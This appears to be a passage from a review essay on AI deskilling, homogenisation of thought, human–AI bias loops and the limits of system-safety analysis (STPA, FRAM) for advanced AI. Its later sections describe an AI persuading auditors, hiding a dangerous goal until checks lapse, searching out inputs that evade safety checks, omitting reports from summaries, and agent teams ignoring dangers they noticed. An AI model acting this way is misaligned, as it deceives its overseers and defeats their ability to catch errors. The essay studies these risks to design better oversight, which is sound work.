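The most discussed workplace evidence comes from a study of colonoscopy. After doctors began using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, they found them in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the published objections. Only 19 doctors took part, and the patients seen before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection. Neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of more advanced growths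 fell significantly, though both would be expected to fall if the doctors had lost skill. The study is a good reason to run a better one, but it is weak evidence on its own.

### Sameness in what AI writes and in what people think

Fears about sameness rest mainly on studies of what models write. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured *epistemic diversity*, meaning the variety of claims about the world in a model's answers. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, wording the request in 200 different ways, and split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims. After grouping claims with the same meaning, they calculated

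D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. D is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. If a model makes four claims equally often, D is 4. If it makes one of them 85% of the time and each of the others 5%, D is only about 1.8.

The diversity of AI answers rose between 2022 and 2025 in every model family except Qwen, contrary to the common view that it is static or shrinking. Giving models web search increased diversity considerably. Larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more. But even the highest-scoring model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621 for diversity, while the top 40 Google results for the same topics scored 3,110. On topics tied to a particular country, answers matched the English Wikipedia more closely than the local-language one for five of the eight countries tested.

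These figures measure the variety of claims available. Hardly anyone reads 200 answers or 40 web pages on one topic, so the variety one person encounters may be quite different. The figures also don't measure accuracy, so a model that made things up could score well. And people could become more alike even as models became more varied, if readers of many different newspapers all switched to the same chatbot.

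Evidence about people is strongest for style. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews studies finding that writing on Reddit and in scientific journals has become less varied as AI use has spread. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that words typical of AI now appear in podcasts. They also note that in controlled studies, AI help improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another.

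Sourati and colleagues also warn that AI may standardise reasoning, but they have much less evidence for that. Tenants who use ChatGPT to write complaints to their landlords may send letters that sound identical even when their problems differ. To find out whether the tenants think alike, someone would have to ask them without the chatbot. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that narrower output will eventually cause knowledge to collapse, but the paper's experiment is about gender bias in stories and does not test this. The WildChat data, which do come from people, gave mixed results.

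### Bias that passes from people to AI and back

A feedback loop between people and AI could turn a small error into a large one. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this in experiments with 1,401 people. In one task, people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, and were slightly biased towards sad. An AI trained on their answers had a stronger bias towards sad, and new people who worked with that AI became more biased in the same direction. Bias grew more than when people interacted only with one another, and participants often did not realise how much the AI had influenced them.

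Glickman and Sharot describe this as a snowball effect, but one round of the feedback loop cannot show how large the effect will become. Suppose people lean 3 points towards an error, the AI doubles the lean it learns, and people add 40% of the AI's lean to their original 3 points. After one round they lean 5.4 points. If the AI keeps retraining on their answers, the lean grows more and more slowly and never passes 15 points. If people add 60% instead, they lean 6.6 points after one round, which looks much the same, but with continued retraining the lean grows without limit. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to run the loop many times with new people.

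Glickman told The Debrief that accurate AI also improved people's judgements. The same article reports that people were less easily influenced when they thought the answers came from another person than from an AI. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that flattery had the same effect whether people thought a human or an AI had written it. This may be because people defer to a machine about faces when they expect it to be accurate, but enjoy praise from any source.

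A feedback loop can also form between one person and a chatbot. Dohnány et al. propose that a chatbot's habit of agreeing and a vulnerable person's existing biases can reinforce each other until they contribute to mental illness. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in most of their recorded conversations with at least moderate potential for distorted reality. Users looked for confirmation, got it and built on it, and the distortion got worse as the exchange went on. This is a serious danger to those users, but it tends to draw each of them into a private delusion rather than lead a whole society into the same error.

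### Why model collapse is a different problem

People often cite *model collapse* as proof that such loops end badly. In model collapse, developers train each model on text from earlier models, and each generation loses more of the original variety. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model learns from a random sample of 1,000 documents. The sample has a 37% chance of leaving the disease out. If it does, and each later model learns only from the previous model's output, those models won't learn about the disease either.

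Human belief does not collapse in the same way, because people keep getting new evidence from books, colleagues and their own experience. A doctor who has treated the disease will not forget it because a chatbot never mentions it, and patients will go on catching it. A model in a collapse experiment gets no such evidence unless somebody supplies it. Developers can also avoid the problem by keeping older data or paying people to write new text, and the rise in diversity that Wright and colleagues measured suggests that they have managed so far.

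Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno worry about a feedback loop in which AI advice shapes human opinion, which then shapes the next model. This could still happen, but no study has yet followed the whole loop. Experiments on models that train on their own output cannot substitute for such a study.

### From a month of chatting to a civilisation

The longest of these trials lasted about a month, and they measured ratings, sums and headlines. A civilisational claim would be that hospitals, courts and governments become worse over years at noticing and fixing mistakes. The trials would support that claim only if the losses outlasted the sessions that caused them, colleagues failed to make up for one another, and the harm exceeded the AI's benefits. If a doctor finds fewer growths alone but more with an AI, patients benefit until the AI fails or misses something the doctor would once have caught.

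A study could narrow this gap by following workplaces instead of individuals. Researchers might randomly divide 240 public benefits offices into three equal groups for three years. One group would get an ordinary AI assistant, another would get one that asks for the worker's own answer before giving its own, and the third would get no assistant. Every six months, the researchers would plant an error in each office's guidance, and in the assistant's answers if the office had one, and record whether staff corrected it within two weeks. The researchers would step in before the error affected anyone's payments. They would also give staff sample cases to decide alone and without AI, to see whether their skills had declined and whether their answers had become more alike.

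With 80 offices in each group and one planted error per office, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correction rate from 80% to 60%. The pattern over time would matter more than any single result. If the gap between the groups was widest at six months and then closed, that would suggest that people adapt. If it widened at every test, that would be the first direct evidence that the influence builds up. Staff in the comparison group would probably use chatbots on their own phones. The researchers would need to record this use too, because it would make any effect look smaller than it was.

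In the final three months, the offices with assistants would work without them. If their staff soon caught errors as often as the comparison group, the damage would be temporary, however wide the gap had become.

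## Whether sociotechnical safety methods work for advanced AI

An experiment in benefits offices could show whether staff still catch errors after years of using AI. Safety engineers want to know, before anything goes wrong, where an error could get through and who should stop it. Many use STPA, Leveson's method for finding hazards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, looked for defects that could interrupt the company's services. If they had done the analysis at the start, it would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

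Advanced AI strains six assumptions behind this kind of work:

- Analysts can name the losses beforehand.
- The control structure stays the same for long enough to analyse.
- The people in charge understand what they control.
- Their feedback does not depend on the thing they are checking.
- Small incidents teach them what is wrong in time to prevent a large one.
- No part of the system works strategically against the controls.

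The method can still work despite a false assumption if analysts notice the problem and record it as a hazard. The most dangerous failures are those that also prevent anyone from noticing them.

### Losses, roles and understanding

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems: a Dutch program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian one that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use to storyboard videos. They found less agreement about what counts as a loss than there is for a plane crash. Losses for the sepsis program included death and injury, as with any medical device, but those for the image generators included loss of creativity and diversity, which people define in different ways. Rismani and colleagues advise analysts to consult the people affected and bring out conflicts between their values. This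 makes the list of losses more complete, but it does not settle whose values should take priority.

Some losses come from interactions that nobody has seen yet. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) try to identify such interactions in advance by inventing scenarios about an electricity grid and a welfare system. Scenarios can identify more of these interactions, but they do not show how many remain unidentified.

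An AI's role can also change while its software stays the same. The Dutch program is meant to support doctors, who make the final decision. If a hospital made its use compulsory, the program would constrain the doctors and so become a controller. Rismani and colleagues recommend drawing the control structure separately for each context. That works for a policy change, which happens on a known date, but less well if doctors gradually stop questioning the warnings.

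Dobbe borrows Leveson's idea of the "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can attempt, but software has no such physical limit, so engineers can keep adding to it until nobody understands it. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case.

People can control things they don't fully understand. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that analysts have applied STPA to organisations in which a chief executive directs thousands of people who together know far more than the executive does. But those people work at human speed, and their interests differ from one another's, so some of them will report a colleague's misconduct. Barrett and colleagues accept that AI may differ in its speed and in how far it could scale up deception.

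### Learning from incidents

Precautions are often introduced only after a disaster, which Kroll and colleagues illustrate with the aviation saying that checklists are "written in blood". Learning from disasters works if the early ones are survivable and resemble the later ones. It also takes time, and there may not be enough when a system acts quickly. If an AI agent makes one change a minute and its monitors need 30 minutes to raise an alarm, it will have made 30 changes before anyone is alerted.

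Slow harms may produce no incident to investigate. To detect that its doctors are losing a skill because they rely on AI, a hospital would have to test them regularly without it, and it will do so only if somebody already suspects a problem.

### When an AI shapes the people who oversee it

An AI's influence on people creates a special difficulty for system safety. An overseer needs feedback about what the AI is doing, a correct picture of the situation, and a standard for what counts as harm, but an AI that people consult every day could change all three.

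If an official reads complaints about an AI only in summaries that the same AI writes, the AI's mistakes can affect both the service and the feedback the official uses to judge it.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, describe how an overseer in a software company could misunderstand the situation. A reviewer receives an AI's code along with its explanation, and tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. They expect this to affect even careful reviewers who are not in a hurry. Mylius considers a stronger version, in which the AI persuades a human auditor that suspicious work is trustworthy. He gives a technical cause, which is that the AI has a channel for addressing the auditor, and a human cause, which is that auditors can be persuaded.

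Standards can change too. The AI's code, tests and documentation gradually become part of the material that people use to judge its later work. Carlucci and colleagues argue that if the AI has a consistent bias, the tests that should catch the bias will come to share it, without any strategy on the AI's part.

The same could happen to a public body. Suppose that before a school authority introduces an AI tutor, it lists pupils becoming unable to write an essay on their own as a loss to prevent. In the first test, 10% of pupils fail, and the share rises by 3 points a year. With a fixed limit of 15%, the alarm goes off after two years. But if the inspectors ask the same AI for advice on standards and each year reset the limit to 5 points above the latest result, the alarm never goes off, even though 40% of pupils fail after ten years.

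By then the inspectors may sincerely believe that writing essays unaided is as outdated as doing long division by hand. If a safety analyst asked them to name the losses that matter, they would not mention essays. STPA starts from what stakeholders value, so it cannot by itself detect that the AI has changed those values.

The inspectors might also be right. Many schools came to care less about long division once calculators were cheap, and hardly anyone thinks that change was the result of manipulation. The test is whether the inspectors would keep their new view after meeting pupils from an area without the tutor and hearing the case against that view from people who had not relied on the AI.

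The authority could protect itself by recording its list of losses before the launch, testing pupils without AI, and requiring a public reason for every change to the list. It should not freeze the list, because that would also preserve the mistakes of whoever wrote it. A hospital's list from 1950 would probably have left out a patient's right to know the diagnosis. The authority would also want outsiders to review the changes, but outsiders will be hard to find if everyone uses the same AI.

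Safety analysts face this problem in their own work. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to propose loss scenarios, and warn that this can skew which dangers people consider. Mylius sees such help as a way to make STPA cheaper. As a simple precaution, analysts can write their own list of scenarios before they look at the AI's.

### What analysts have found inside AI companies

Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for the same situation. Using STPA, Mylius identified human and organisational causes that the sketch had not spelled out. For example, staff might notice a serious problem but delay shutting the AI down because of commercial pressure, or because they lacked the authority to overrule research managers. The sketch was not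 meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have revealed the same causes.

Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to model a typical company whose own programmers use an AI coding agent. They applied three methods:

- **Reading safety policies as design documents** produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the policies name someone who can widen an AI's use before an audit, but nobody with a matching power to narrow it. Such a person may exist without the public knowing.
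- **STPA** showed that an order to stop the AI could be correct and still come too late, because the warning or the decision had taken too long.
- **The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)**, which looks at how ordinary variation in people's work can add up, suggested that several safeguards could weaken together. Exceptions to the rules accumulate, staff remove alarms that have never caught anything, and reviewers have more code to read.

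These failures are possible but have not been observed. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank the dangers because they had no access to a company's internal records. They recommend that companies give auditors regular figures, such as how long it takes to act on an alert and how much AI-written code each reviewer handles. Auditors could use these figures to detect a gradual weakening of safeguards that a written policy would not reveal.

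None of this work tests the methods at the scale of a civilisation. Carlucci and colleagues limit their analysis to the company because they think including society's losses would make it too diffuse. Barrett and colleagues leave out self-improving AI, systems with several AI agents, and systems that no single controller directs. They call it an open question whether their approach would work for AI as capable as people in general.

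STPA might still help with a narrow question about society, such as who would find out if popular chatbots all gave the same wrong answer about a medicine. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects, but a doctor who files one may not know that the patient had followed a chatbot's advice. Chatbot companies know what their systems said but not what happened to the patient. An analyst who diagrammed who reports what to whom would find that nobody receives both pieces of information. A regulator could begin to fix that by adding a question to the form about whether the patient had followed a chatbot's advice.

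### Teams of AI agents

STPA and the older theories of accidents grew out of studies of human organisations. Companies now run teams of AI agents, so researchers can test whether the same ideas apply to them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% at $4,000 each, then discharging the rest at $500 each, would cost an average of $1,445.

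Teams of agents running Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did, missing about 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the last two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing a single agent, or by testing the same team on another task.

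Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and more likely to ignore or explain away dangers they saw. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association, and it was weaker in the news task.

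On the sepsis task, several familiar remedies did not reliably close the gap: having agents review one another's work, having them report concerns to the manager, and making each agent personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. Naming a safety lead without the written requirements helped less consistently.

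*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different users instead of on a common task. Across 77 scenarios, it compared one coordinator serving all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents could communicate.

| What users shared | One coordinator | One agent per user | What helped the team |
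|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% of the best possible result | 30% | A leader told to put the most valuable jobs first |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% of the best possible result | 81% | Telling the agents the order of priority |
| A full clinic calendar | 84% of urgent cases handled properly | 70% | Firmer instructions on booking, which raised the figure to 95% |
| A group order or booking | Honoured a user's special request about twice as often as the team | About half as often | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

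In the budget task, many agents in large teams never did anything. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when agents could not message one another but could still read shared patient notes.

When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders with a leader in charge of checkout, 47% succeeded, about the same as when they reran the orders unchanged. The agents had usually sent the special request, but it often had not reached the agent placing the order in time. Making that agent read its messages before ordering raised the success rate to 73%. This supports Leveson's approach, since the right remedy depended on which part of the control structure was missing.

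Both studies suggest that theories of human organisations can help find problems in AI teams, but that the theories' explanations and remedies need to be tested again on AI. The officers Sagan studied hid near misses because they feared blame. The AI agents had no careers to protect, and Srinivasan and colleagues think the agents may have ignored problems partly because they had been trained to stay within their instructions. High-reliability organisations also rely on people noticing different things, which copies of one model may not do. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), two of four models allocated a resource better when each of the nine agents in a group saw a different number. Giving all nine the same number did not help.

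AI teams do have the advantage that researchers can run them repeatedly. Trist could compare only one pair of coal faces, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and team structure about 30 times. A company could use STPA to list the ways a team might fail, then run the team many times to see which failures happen. Such tests would not show how people respond to the team over several years.

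### Whether general-purpose AI can be safe

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. A claim that software is safe means little without a description of where people will use it, and developers sell general-purpose AI for uses they cannot list. Dobbe therefore suggests using simpler models built for the specific task in many safety-critical settings.

This is a strong argument against certifying a model once for every purpose, but a weaker one against certifying it for a particular use. Rismani and colleagues, who include Dobbe, could not draw a useful boundary around everything people might do with an image generator, but they could draw one around making and publishing a storyboard. Simpler models also help hospitals more than they help people at home, who will probably ask a general chatbot about a medicine because it is already on their phones.

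Kroll and colleagues reject questions about hypothetical future AI as a distraction from real systems, and they think AI is less novel than many safety researchers believe. Their warning about distraction is useful because a company that worries about superintelligence can still neglect the chatbot it sells today.

System safety has always dealt with things that do not exist yet, and engineers get the most from STPA when they use it early in a design. If they can analyse an aircraft that has not been built, they can also ask what would happen if next year's AI worked faster than its monitors. The further ahead they look, the more they have to guess, so the objection that advanced AI does not exist yet is stronger against confident predictions than against asking such questions.

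### Goals inside a component

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, also object to these methods. If an AI has a dangerous goal and understands that people are checking it, it may behave well until the checks no longer matter. On this view, studying only how the parts of a system interact will miss the worst cases. Kroll and colleagues recommend assuming that the people in a system act in good faith. That is sensible when investigating a tired operator, but an AI's good faith may be in doubt.

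Rare weaknesses in a safety check matter much more when an AI system searches for them. If one input in 1,000 gets past the check, a system that makes random mistakes will get past it about once in every 1,000 attempts. A system that searches for such an input may need many attempts to find one, but can then use it every time.

FRAM is open to this criticism, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. STPA is less open to it, since Barrett and colleagues include a loss scenario in which the AI has different goals from those its controller assumes, and follows orders only when they don't interfere with those goals. An analyst can therefore record the danger, but the analysis won't reveal whether a particular AI has such goals. Barrett and colleagues say their framework is not meant to solve alignment.

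### Combining the approaches

Analysts can use STPA to identify which assumptions about an AI each safeguard depends on, and alignment researchers can test those assumptions. If the researchers cannot show that the AI will report problems honestly, the organisation should find another source of information or give the AI less power.

For example, a hospital might receive 1,000 staff reports a week about medication problems and have an AI summarise them for its safety officer. An STPA diagram would show that the officer learns about problems only through the AI. The hospital could then send the officer 50 original reports a week, picked at random, to compare with the summary. If the AI leaves out 20 of the 1,000 reports each week, there is about a 64% chance that the officer sees at least one of them in the first week, and about a 95% chance within three weeks. This check works whether the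 AI leaves reports out by mistake or on purpose, provided it cannot influence which ones the hospital picks. But it would help less if years of reading the summaries had changed the officer's idea of which problems are serious.

No single safeguard will cover every danger. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that misaligned AI, misuse, organisational failure and competition have different causes and may need different remedies. For example, random sampling would not prevent the AI from being stolen, and a hurried officer could still leave the reports unread after security improved.

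The approaches are hardest to combine when the AI is much better at strategy than its overseers. Analysts might then be unable to find any arrangement of people and checks that would remain effective. Barrett and colleagues think the analysis could still be worth doing, because it could show designers that they should not build the system.
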